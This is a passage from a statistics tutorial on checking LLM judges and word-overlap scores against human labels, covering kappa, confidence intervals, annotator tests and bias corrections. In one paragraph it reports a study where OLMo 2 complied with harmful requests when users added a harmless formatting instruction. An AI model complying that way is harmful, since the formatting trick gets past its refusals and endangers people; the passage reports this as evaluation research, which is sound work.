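Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items. With 50 items, the team can hardly distinguish a judge that misses most false answers from one that catches four in five. At a base rate of 2%, a random sample of 200 would contain about four false answers, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity.

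The more familiar interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable when *p* is near 0 or 1. For example, Hopkins and colleagues' judge matched their annotator on all ten examples of sycophancy. The familiar formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

Researchers often use the bootstrap to compute intervals for J and kappa. They draw a new sample of the same size from the calibration set, with replacement, recompute the measure, repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* does this for Mistral Large, which judged two models' answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.49, and 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The second interval includes zero, so the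 judge may have been unable to tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, which a single J for both models would have hidden.

These intervals assume that the items are independent and randomly sampled. Fifty sentences from five long answers contain less information than fifty sentences from fifty answers. The intervals also don't account for errors in the reference labels, and labeling more items with the same fact-checker would not reduce those errors.

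### Sampling by the proxy's own verdicts

When positives are rare, researchers often let the judge label everything, then have a human annotator check equal numbers of its positive and negative verdicts. This gives the annotator enough positive verdicts, but the agreement figure then describes the balanced sample rather than the full dataset.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced an unwanted behaviour in the open language model OLMo 2 back to its training data. After one stage of training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. GPT-5-mini rated each response for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 counted as harmful. To check these labels, one person independently labelled a random 250 responses that GPT-5-mini had labelled harmful and 250 that it had labelled clean.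 The two sets of labels agreed on 90.6% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.81, which Xiao and Aranguri call strong agreement.

Kappa adds no information to the 90.6% agreement. Because the sample contains equal numbers of the judge's two verdicts, chance agreement is 50% whatever the annotator says, so kappa is always twice the agreement minus one. The sample shows how often the annotator confirmed the judge's verdicts, and it would give a good estimate of precision if the paper reported agreement separately for the responses judged harmful and those judged clean. Sensitivity also depends on how many harmful responses the judge missed among all those it called clean, and in most collections the clean group is far larger than the harmful one.

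An agreement of 90.6% leaves 47 disagreements. Xiao and Aranguri do not report how many of them fell in each half, and they do not describe the pool from which they drew the responses. The following numbers are therefore an illustration. Suppose the annotator confirmed 225 of the 250 harmful verdicts and 228 of the 250 clean ones, which gives the reported 90.6%, and suppose the judge had flagged 2% of the pool. Per 10,000 responses, that means:

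| | Actually harmful | Actually clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Judge: clean | 862 | 8,938 | 9,800 |

The 22 errors among the 250 clean verdicts scale up to 862 missed harmful responses in the full pool. The judge flags 180 of the 1,042 harmful responses, a sensitivity of about 17%. Its agreement over the whole pool is still 91%, but kappa is about 0.27.

The result depends heavily on the missing details. If all 47 disagreements were harmful verdicts that the annotator rejected, the judge would have missed no harmful responses in the sample, and its estimated sensitivity would be 100%. If all 47 were clean verdicts that the annotator rejected, it would be about 10%. The estimate also depends on the share of responses the judge flagged as harmful, which was 7.63% for the original model and 1.17% after the most effective change to the training data. With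 7.63% flagged and the same 225 and 228 confirmations, sensitivity would be about 46%.

Xiao and Aranguri may still be right about the effect of their changes. If the judge missed the same proportion of harmful responses before and after retraining, and rarely flagged harmless ones, it would understate both rates but give roughly the right relative reduction. The absolute rates are much less certain. If they had reported the two confirmation rates and the flagged share, readers could have done the calculation themselves, weighting each half of the sample by its share of the pool.

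### Kappa thresholds

After measuring agreement, the team must decide whether it is good enough. Many researchers accept a proxy if its kappa counts as "moderate" or "strong", but authors use these words for different ranges, and the words obscure the effect of the base rate. The judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity would seem strong at a base rate of 50% and weak at 2%.

A threshold on kappa can still catch failures that accuracy doesn't show. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani et al., 2026) studied models' chains of thought on questions designed to expose social stereotypes, to find which habits of reasoning precede a biased answer. The researchers used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to label about 251,000 pieces of reasoning. Two people first labelled 100 pieces by hand. The researchers used some of these labels to choose a judge model and prompt, and kept the rest for the final test.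 They dropped any label type for which the judge's kappa with the human labels was below 0.3.

| Type of label | Accuracy | Kappa | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses outside knowledge about a demographic group | 0.94 | 0.84 | Kept |
| Overthinking | 0.83 | 0.64 | Kept |
| Uses outside knowledge about the topic | 0.64 | 0.30 | Kept |
| Missing logic | 0.49 | 0.18 | Dropped |
| Unresolved | 0.77 | 0.07 | Dropped |

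Accuracy would have been a poor guide, as the last row shows. The judge matched the human labels for "Unresolved" 77% of the time, which was more often than for outside knowledge about the topic, but barely more often than chance would predict.

Choosing a judge on one set of labels and testing it on another is good practice, because the judge that scores best on a small sample usually does so partly by chance. The two parts contain 21 and 86 pieces, which makes 107 rather than 100, and the published figures don't fully separate the two steps, since the final table covers all the human labels, including those used to select the judge. The figures for agreement between the human annotators have a similar problem. On a pilot set of 12 pieces, their kappa for one label rose from 0.25 to 1.00 after they refined the instructions, but they measured the improvement on the same 12 pieces.

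With about 100 pieces, a cut-off of 0.3 is also less reliable than it looks. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.48 for the kappa of 0.30, and from 0.02 to 0.34 for the kappa of 0.18. These intervals overlap, so the kept and dropped labels may have the same true kappa.

The checked sample also doesn't resemble the full collection. Ramineni and colleagues assigned 80% of the sampling weight to wrong answers, while the same models were wrong on about 10% of all questions. The accuracy and F1 for overthinking imply that both the judge and the humans found it in more than half of the checked pieces. In the full data from those models, the average reasoning lengths with and without the label imply that the judge applied it to only about 15% of pieces. Kappa depends on the base rate, so the 0.64 measured on the sample may not hold for the labels used in the analysis.

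### Comparing the judge with human annotators

Another common rule is to accept a judge that agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This is sensible because no fixed level of accuracy or F1 counts as good. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a human annotator will sometimes disagree with the majority verdict on a hard task.

Comparing a judge's agreement with the majority verdict to the agreement between two annotators can make the judge look more accurate than it is. If three annotators each have the 10% error rate from before, any two of them agree on 82% of items. A judge with the same error rate will agree with their majority verdict on about 88%, because the majority is more accurate than any one annotator, so the judge seems better than the annotators when it is only as good. A judge that errs on 16% of items would agree with the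 majority about 82% of the time and would wrongly appear to be as good as the annotators.

The alternative annotator test, from Calderon and colleagues, avoids this by comparing how well the judge and each human annotator match the remaining annotators.

1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, typically 50 to 100, and the judge labels it too.
2. The researchers leave out one annotator. On each item, they calculate the share of the remaining annotators whose label the judge matches, and the share that the left-out person matches. For numerical ratings they use the distance from the others' ratings.
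3. The judge gets a point on every item where it does at least as well as the person, and the person gets a point on every item where they do at least as well as the judge. Both get a point for a tie. Dividing by the number of items gives each of them an advantage probability.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's probability is higher than the person's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
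5. The researchers repeat steps 2 to 4 for every annotator and adjust the results for the number of tests. Without this adjustment, more annotators would mean more chances for the judge to win by luck.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the test uses 100 answers and leaves out annotator A. A and the judge tie whenever the other two annotators disagree, because each matches one of them. Suppose they tie on 86 answers in total, the judge does better on 5, and A does better on 9. Ties count for both, so the judge's advantage probability is 91% and A's is 95%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins (*p* < 0.001) even though it did slightly worse than A. With an allowance of 0.1, it doesn't win (*p* is about 0.06).

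The choice of ε can therefore decide the outcome. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε across their ten datasets, almost every model passed with ε above 0.3 and almost every model failed with ε below 0.05. They accept any value that researchers can justify, for example by how much annotation costs or how serious a mistake would be. This is reasonable, but a pass then means little unless the report states ε and the reason for choosing it.

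The result also depends on the human annotators. Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge may pass because it was compared with weak annotators, and they ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree. Even with good annotators, the best possible judge of yes-or-no labels under this test always gives the majority verdict, so if the annotators share a mistake, a judge scores better by repeating it.

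The original test requires the same people to label every item, which ruled out 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues wanted to use. Their replacement needs at least three human labels per item, but different people can label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after the swap. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but handles several annotators. The judge passes if the swap is unlikely to increase disagreement by more than 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the allowed drop in alpha is 0.04.

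In simulations with known answers and 200 items, this test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated humans and less than 5% of those that were less accurate. Real data rarely have established labels to check the test against, but one set of images did. On those images, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across all the datasets, judges given a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning passed in 71 of 201 cases. Every text model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasion.

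The allowance weakens the test when people hardly agree. If the human alpha is 0.05, the test permits a loss of 0.095, which is more than the entire alpha. Replacing one of the three labels with a random one would reduce alpha to about 0.02, so a random labeller could pass. Omar and colleagues found that this began to happen when human agreement fell below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Below 0.2, the team needs clearer instructions or better annotators before it can learn much about a judge.

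### Fixing the rule in advance

The verdict of every rule in this section can depend on the choice of measure, threshold, allowance and sample. A team that makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a version that its judge passes, and may do so without intending to cheat. Suppose ten prompts all have a true agreement of 84%, and the team tries each on 50 items and keeps the best. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 91% on average. In the experiments by Omar and colleagues, the number of passes rose from 71 to 95 when each judge could use whichever prompt worked best on a dataset. Some of those prompts were probably better and others were probably lucky, and only testing them on fresh items could show which.

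The rule should also depend on how the team will use the labels. To estimate how many answers are false, the team needs a J clearly above zero, because it can correct for a known error rate later. To train a probe on examples of falsehood, it should check precision at the training data's base rate, since a precision of 16% would mean that about five out of six positive examples were wrong. A search for rare cases of deception needs high sensitivity, and the team may accept many false alarms if a person reviews every flag. To rank neurons, the team could require that the proxy's top 50 include most of the 20 neurons with the largest measured effects.

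It is best to apply thresholds to the lower end of the interval, so that a small calibration set makes them harder to pass. If the team requires the lower end for sensitivity to be at least 60%, its judge must catch at least 31 of the 40 false answers in the calibration set. The judge in the first table caught 24. The team could improve the prompt, but it would need newly labelled answers for a second test.

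## How a proxy goes wrong in one direction

More proxy labels make an estimate more precise, but they don't necessarily make it more accurate. Suppose again that 20% of answers are false, and that a good judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In every 1,000 answers, it misses 20 of the 200 false ones and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 true ones, so on average it flags 22% of answers as false, 2 points above the true rate. The table shows the 95% confidence interval around that 22% as the judge labels more answers.

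| Answers labelled | Typical interval | How often such an interval contains the true 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9% to 30.1% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 19.4% to 24.6% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 21.2% to 22.8% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 21.7% to 22.3% | Almost never |

With 100 answers, the interval is wide enough to include the right value most of the time. With 100,000, it is narrow and wrong. The expected squared error of the estimate has two parts:

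bias² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

where *p* is the share of answers that the judge flags and *n* is the number of answers. Only the second part shrinks as *n* grows. With a bias of 2 points, the first part is already the larger one at about 430 answers, so labelling the rest of the 100,000 improves the estimate very little.

The bias in a rate depends on how far the two kinds of error cancel out:

proxy rate − true rate = (false positives − false negatives) / *n*

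Random mistakes can also shift a rate. If 200 of every 1,000 answers are false and a labeller reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, it wrongly flags 80 true answers and misses only 20 false ones, so the measured rate of false answers rises from 20% to 26%. Errors that depend on some property of the answer can also create a difference between two groups that have the same actual rate, which random reversals can't do.

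### Measuring a different property

A proxy may be good at measuring something other than what the team wants to know. Valjakka and colleagues studied this in question-answering datasets, which store a short correct answer for each question. Researchers use two definitions of a hallucination in such datasets, often without saying which:

- Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the stored answer doesn't support.
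- Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination if it contains a claim that the stored answer contradicts, or a specific, checkable claim that is false.

The two definitions give different labels to correct answers that add something true, like the earlier one about Canberra. If the stored answer is right, every hallucination under the second definition is also one under the first. A labeller that applied the first definition perfectly would therefore never miss a factual error, and all its mistakes would be false positives.

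The researchers took 300 questions from three datasets and collected answers from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness and found 401 hallucinations. Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers twice. One prompt used the faithfulness definition and prohibited outside knowledge. The other used the factual definition and stated that information missing from the stored answer is not the same as information that contradicts it. Adding up the published counts for the three models gives these totals:

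| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: false positives / false negatives | Factual prompt: false positives / false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 / 4 | 76 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 / 15 | 58 / 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 / 50 | 65 / 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 / 43 | 54 / 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 / 48 | 95 / 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 / 61 | 51 / 136 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 / 108 | 26 / 260 |

The most extreme case was GPT-5.4 on Mistral's answers. With the faithfulness prompt it flagged 297 of the 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had accepted, and missed no hallucinations. Its kappa with the annotator was 0.021, barely above chance. With the factual prompt it made 40 false positives and 17 false negatives, and kappa rose to 0.619.

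The factual prompt was also longer and included a step-by-step decision procedure, which might have helped by itself. To check, the researchers wrote a short version of the factual prompt and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt, then ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini.

| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness definition | kappa 0.41 | kappa 0.31 |
| Factual definition | kappa 0.71 | kappa 0.74 |

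The definition made most of the difference. Adding structure to the wrong definition increased false positives from 266 to 317. A third main prompt, which added more rules to the factual definition, did not consistently improve the results either.

Another experiment tested whether elaboration in the answers was causing the false positives. The researchers removed elaborations from answers that a judge had labelled with the faithfulness prompt, then had the judge label them again. The false-positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Of the acceptable answers, 45 went from wrongly flagged to correctly passed, and 4 went the other way. These figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 73 of 138 acceptable answers before the edit and 32 after it. Elaboration therefore explains more than half of the false positives, but many have some other cause.

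Claude Opus 4.7 did much better than GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt, with a kappa of 0.693 on Mistral's answers. Valjakka and colleagues don't identify the reason, but they suggest that the two judges interpret an ambiguous criterion differently. Yet the prompt was fairly explicit, since it defined a hallucination as any claim that the stored answer did not support. GPT-5.4 may have followed this definition more literally. If so, the instruction caused its errors, and a judge that followed it even more closely would have made more of them.

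Llama-3-8B was the exception to the general improvement. The factual prompt reduced its false positives from 216 to 26 but raised its false negatives from 108 to 260. Llama missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. All seven judges, including Llama, had passed a test of six simple cases written to check that they could follow the factual prompt. Passing a few simple cases doesn't show which way a judge will err on real answers.

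The reference labels have limits too. The main results depend on one annotator. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 90.3%, with a kappa of 0.81. That much disagreement can't explain GPT-5.4's 381 false positives, but it makes small differences between the better judges hard to interpret. The researchers did not record how often the annotators had to look beyond the stored answer. Of the 900 answers, 258 stop mid-text because the model reached its length limit. The annotators followed nearly the same rule as the factual prompt, so some of the improvement in agreement was to be expected. Labels based on the faithfulness definition might have favoured the other prompt, but the researchers did not collect any.

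### How a word-overlap score can err either way

Many studies of hallucination detectors use no judge at all. They label answers with ROUGE-L, a score originally designed for summaries, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. In its usual form,

ROUGE-L = 2 × length of the shared sequence / (words in the answer + words in the stored answer)

An answer that scores below a cut-off counts as a hallucination. If the stored answer is one word and the model's answer of *n* words includes it, the score is 2/(*n* + 1). With the common cut-off of 0.3, such an answer counts as a hallucination if it has six or more words, even when it is correct. For example, if the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the stored answer is "1813", a 12-word sentence that gives the right year scores 0.15. A wrong answer of "23 episodes" passes with a score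 of 0.5 if the stored answer is "24 episodes".

In the experiments by Valjakka and colleagues, ROUGE-L erred mostly in the opposite direction, with 63 false positives and 195 false negatives. The researchers chose the cut-offs that agreed best with the human labels, and these were far lower, at about 0.03 to 0.07 depending on the model. A long correct answer can pass at that level, but so can a false one that shares a word or two with the stored answer. Changing the cut-off reduced one kind of error but increased the other, because the score doesn't measure truth. Even with cut-offs tuned on the full set of human labels, kappa stayed between 0.40 and 0.48.

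### Errors that follow a property of the answer

A proxy can be fairly accurate overall and still give a false result if its error rate varies with a property the team is studying. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model's long answers are false more often than its short ones. In fact, 20% of each are false. The judge catches 90% of false answers in both groups, but it wrongly flags a larger share of true answers when they are long.

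| Per 1,000 answers | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| False answers flagged | 180 | 180 |
| True answers flagged | 40 | 160 |
| Rate the judge reports | 22% | 34% |

The judge's labels show a difference of 12 points where there is none. With 10,000 answers in each group, the 95% interval would run from about 10.8 to 13.2 points, so the team would probably report the difference with confidence.

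Correcting both groups with the judge's average error rates would widen the false difference between them. If the groups are the same size, the judge's overall specificity is 0.875, and a correction based on that figure recovers the right overall rate of 20%. But the same correction applied to each group gives about 12% for short answers and 28% for long ones, a difference of 15.5 points before rounding. The team needs to measure specificity separately for short and long answers.

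The data from Valjakka and colleagues contain a real case of this. The human annotator judged that Mistral hallucinated in 51.0% of its answers and Llama in 44.7%, a difference of 6.3 points. GPT-5-mini with the faithfulness prompt put the rates at 89.3% and 67.0%, a difference of 22.3 points. With the factual prompt, the difference was 11.0 points. A researcher who used either set of GPT-5-mini labels would have ranked the two models correctly but overstated the difference between them.

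The same problem affects tests of detectors. In the example above, a detector that only checks whether an answer is long is useless, with an AUROC of 0.50 against the true labels. Against the judge's labels it scores about 0.57, because the judge's mistakes are concentrated in the long answers. Other detectors whose scores rise with length would benefit in the same way, even if the link to length were less obvious.

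Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues found this effect at a much larger scale in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025). They tested published hallucination detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of questions. They labelled every answer twice, with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They also tested answer length as a detector. The table gives the average AUROC over the three sets for Mistral's answers to prompts without worked examples.

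| Detector | What it measures | Against ROUGE labels | Against judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Number of tokens, or word pieces | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Eigenscore | Variation in the model's activations over repeated answers | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning over repeated answers | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | How unlikely the model found its own words | 0.737 | 0.570 |

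Answer length predicted the ROUGE labels better than every published detector did, because ROUGE labels most long answers as hallucinations. Eigenscore did better than semantic entropy on the ROUGE labels but worse on the judge's labels. For Mistral, Eigenscore also correlated more strongly with length (0.89, compared with 0.63 for semantic entropy). A team that relied on the ROUGE labels would have chosen Eigenscore, the detector that was better at recognising long answers.

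Among the published detectors, perplexity had the largest fall in score, from 0.852 to 0.584 on one set of questions. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% fall because they divide by the lower score. It is 31% of the original score.

Two further results point to length as the cause. The researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding any claims, and the AUROC against ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on the same questions. They also put five question-and-answer examples in the prompt, which encouraged the models to give short answers like the stored ones. With these examples, the AUROC of length for Llama fell from 0.790 to 0.692 against ROUGE labels and rose from 0.643 to 0.671 against the judge's labels. ROUGE could penalise length much less when answers were in the expected format.

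The judge's labels are also a proxy, and the evidence for them is limited. People labelled 200 answers, chosen to focus on cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the results don't describe ordinary answers. In this sample, human labels matched 73.6% of the judge's hallucination labels and 40.1% of ROUGE's. Parts of the paper describe ROUGE as having high precision, but its results table doesn't support this. Length still has an AUROC of 0.644 against the judge's labels. Long answers may really contain more errors, as Janiak and colleagues believe, or the judge may share some of ROUGE's tendency to penalise length. Telling these explanations apart would require human labels on a random sample, grouped by length.

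### How the labelling set-up pushes the verdict

The prompt for a language model judge often includes a few worked examples with their correct verdicts. The model may learn more from these than its user intended, including how often each verdict occurs. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B a prompt with four examples and having it accept or reject another model's answers to questions about videos.

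The researchers prepared four sets of examples with different mixtures of accepted and rejected answers. They took 200 answers from each of two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and used the same answers with every set of examples. Two people also labelled the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 decided the cases where they disagreed. In the human verdicts, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers were accepted.

| Examples in the prompt | Judge's acceptance rate | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
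|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

Examples that were mostly accepted raised the judge's acceptance rate to 29.5 points above the human rate, while examples that were mostly rejected had almost no effect. MSVD-QA showed the same pattern, with a rise of 19.5 points. Over the full NExT-QA test set, the judge accepted 82.2% of answers with the mostly accepted examples, 26.8 points more than its average with the other three sets of examples. On MSVD-QA, the difference was 15.6 points. In these full runs, the model that wrote the answers also saw the examples, so the 200 fixed answers are cleaner evidence about the judge.

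Ahmad and colleagues conclude that unbalanced examples can inflate a benchmark score but not lower it, at least for mixtures in the range they tested. They suggest that the judge already leans slightly towards acceptance, so examples that favour acceptance would add to this lean, while examples that favour rejection would first have to overcome it. They did not record the probabilities needed to test this explanation, and their results don't support it very well, because with balanced examples the judge accepted fewer answers than the humans in three of four cases.

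The evidence for the one-directional pattern is also limited, because only one set of examples favoured acceptance and only one favoured rejection. The set that favoured acceptance also had a different mix of question types. The researchers argue that this can't account for such a large jump, because the judge's acceptance rate varied by only about 9 points between question types. That makes the mix of verdicts the most likely cause, but another set with the usual question types would have been a stronger test. The safest conclusion is that the examples can change a judge's verdicts a great deal, but that the absence of a downward effect is unconfirmed.

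The choice of a single example in a prompt can reverse a conclusion. Ahmad and colleagues also compared prompts containing no examples with prompts containing one, using five different draws of the example. On NExT-QA, the judge accepted 55.1% of answers without an example and between 53.1% and 71.2% with one, depending on the draw. A team that tried only one draw could therefore report anything from a 2-point loss in accuracy to a 16-point gain. The average improvement over the five draws was 5.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.126). The example affected both the answers and the judge's verdicts, so this range doesn't measure the judge's instability alone, but it does show why a result from a single prompt is weak evidence. The researchers recommend balancing the verdicts in the examples and averaging over at least four draws.

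### Testing for systematic error

A team can start by comparing the number of false positives with the number of false negatives in the calibration set, because the total number of errors doesn't show whether the proxy errs more in one direction. In the NExT-QA table, the judge given mostly accepted examples made 73 errors, split 66 to 7 between the two types, while the judge given one of the balanced sets made 82. The first judge was biased, as the split shows, but it had the higher raw agreement.

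To check whether a judge's errors lean in one direction, the team can calculate how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one it found. Suppose a judge makes 16 errors on 200 answers. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but one at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. A calibration set of this size can therefore detect a strong lean but may miss a moderate one. An even split guarantees an accurate rate only at the sample's base rate, so for other collections the team needs separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

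The next test is to break the errors down by properties that might matter, such as answer length, the question's source dataset and the model that wrote the answer. In the earlier example of short and long answers, with 100 of each in the calibration set, the team would expect the judge to flag about 4 of the 80 true short answers and 16 of the 80 true long ones. The difference of 15 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 25 points, so the team would probably notice it. With 50 answers in total, the expected counts are 1 of 20 and 4 of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

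The more properties a team checks, the more likely it is to find at least one effect that isn't there. With ten unrelated properties and the usual 5% threshold, the chance is about 40%. It's better to choose the important properties beforehand, particularly any the team plans to compare in its results, and to confirm unexpected patterns on newly labelled answers.

Some items are also harder for both humans and judges. Valjakka and colleagues found that their three best judges, using the factual prompt, disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The second human annotator also agreed less often with the first on the longest answers, with a kappa of 0.83 for complete answers and 0.75 for those cut off at the length limit. The three judges' kappas fell by more, to between 0.53 and 0.58, so difficulty probably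 explains only part of the decline. Comparing the judge with a second human on the same group of answers helps to show how large that part is.

A breakdown can show where errors occur but not why. Long answers may cover different topics from short ones, and the topic could be misleading the judge. To find the cause, the team can change only the suspected property, as the researchers did when they removed elaborations and repeated sentences.

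*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) automated a version of this test for judges that choose the better of two responses. A language model examines a judge's mistakes and suggests features the judge may favor, such as novelty or an exact match with the source text. It then rewrites the wrong response in each pair to include the suspected feature while trying to preserve the original outcome. If the judge then picks the wrong response more often, the system records the feature as a bias. Across seven judges, the average error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points on JudgeBench, a benchmark whose pairs have objectively correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

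These averages probably overstate the effect, because they cover only the features that the system kept, and it keeps any feature that raises the error rate even slightly. Some of the 14 to 48 features that it recorded for each judge may have passed by luck. A second test on fresh pairs would remove most of those. The method also relies on the rewriting model to change only the intended feature. Lai and colleagues report that, in their checks, neither greater length nor altered answers caused the effects.

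A team can run a small version of the test by hand. If its judge wrongly flags 16 of 80 true long answers, the team can shorten all 80 while keeping them true, then run the judge again. Because any rewriting may change some verdicts, the team should also reword another copy of each answer at the same length. If shortening removes many more of the false flags than rewording does, length is probably the cause. If both have the same effect, the team should look for something else the long answers have in common.

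## Correcting an estimate with a small set of reference labels

A team that knows how its proxy errs can correct a rate or an average without changing any labels. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 answers and flags 3,000 (30%) as false. A fact-checker labels a separate random sample of 200 answers from the same collection, and the judge labels those too.

| | Fact-checker: false | Fact-checker: true | Total |
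|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: false | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Judge: true | 6 | 134 | 140 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

The fact-checker finds 46 false answers, so the base rate estimated from the reference labels alone is 23%. The standard error is √(0.23 × 0.77 / 200), or 2.98 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 5.8 points. The judge's 10,000 labels give an estimate of 30% with a margin of 0.9 points, from 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 10,000). The two intervals don't overlap. The corrections below are meant to combine the small bias of the first estimate with some of the precision of the second.

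### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the earlier formula, share flagged = (1 − specificity) + J × base rate, for the base rate gives

base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, sensitivity is 40/46 and specificity is 134/154, both about 87.0%, so J is 0.740 and

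(0.300 + 0.870 − 1) / 0.740 = 0.170 / 0.740 = 0.23

The numerator subtracts the 13% of answers that the judge would flag even if every answer were true. Dividing by J then corrects for the judge's weak response to false answers.

The margin has to include the uncertainty in both error rates. With *p* for the share flagged, θ for the base rate, *s*₁ for sensitivity, *s*₀ for specificity, *n* for the 10,000 proxy labels and *m* for the 200 calibration items,

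variance ≈ [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + ( (1 − θ)*s*₀(1 − *s*₀) + θ*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) )/*m* ] / J²

The variance is (0.000021 + 0.000566) / 0.547 = 0.00107, which gives a margin of 6.4 points. The team would have done better to ignore the judge and use the fact-checker's labels alone. The correction uses the 200 labels only to estimate two error rates and leaves out their direct evidence that 46 of 200 randomly chosen answers are false. It also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because dividing by J² multiplies the variance by 1.8 when J is 0.74 and by 25 when J is 0.2.

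### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in *Science* in 2023. It needs no separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity:

estimate = mean proxy label − mean of (proxy − reference) on the calibration set

In the calibration set, the judge wrongly flags 20 answers and misses 6, so it overstates the rate by (20 − 6)/200, or 7 points. Subtracting this from the judge's rate of 30% gives a corrected estimate of 23%. The corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's rate is off on average by its average error, and the correction subtracts an unbiased estimate of that error.

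The same subtraction works for averages of numbers. If automatic scores for 10,000 feature explanations average 0.70, and the scores for a random 200 of them average 0.08 higher than human ratings on the same scale, the corrected average is 0.62. The subtraction can also correct an average of gradient estimates using a few interventions.

The variance is

Var(proxy)/*n* + Var(proxy − reference)/*m*

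The judge's error is +1 on 20 answers, −1 on 6 and 0 on the other 174. Its mean is 14/200 = 0.07 and its mean square is 26/200 = 0.13, so its variance is 0.13 − 0.07² = 0.1251. The variance of the corrected estimate is 0.21/10,000 + 0.1251/200 = 0.000647, which gives a margin of 5.0 points. Almost all of this variance comes from the second term, so labelling another 100,000 answers with the judge would hardly reduce the margin.

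This improves on the 5.8 points from the fact-checker alone because the judge's errors vary less than the labels do (0.1251 compared with 0.1771). A worse judge's errors can vary more than the labels, and using that judge would then make the estimate less precise.

### Choosing how much weight the proxy gets

PPI++, a refinement by Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic, prevents this with a weight λ on the proxy:

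estimate = mean reference label + λ × (proxy mean on the large set − proxy mean on the calibration set)

With λ = 0 the estimate uses the reference labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is plain prediction-powered inference. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = Cov(proxy, reference) / [ (1 + *m*/*n*) × Var(proxy) ]

In the example, the covariance is 40/200 − 0.30 × 0.23 = 0.131, so λ is 0.131 / (1.02 × 0.21) = 0.61. The weight has a simple meaning. Of the answers that the judge flags, 40 out of 60, or 67%, are false, compared with 6 out of 140, or 4%, of those it passes. A flag therefore raises the chance that an answer is false by about 62 points, whereas plain prediction-powered inference counts it as 100. (The small difference between 0.62 and 0.61 comes from the factor 1.02.)

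At the best weight, the variance is

Var(reference)/*m* − Cov² / [ *m*(1 + *m*/*n*) × Var(proxy) ] = 0.000886 − 0.000401 = 0.000485

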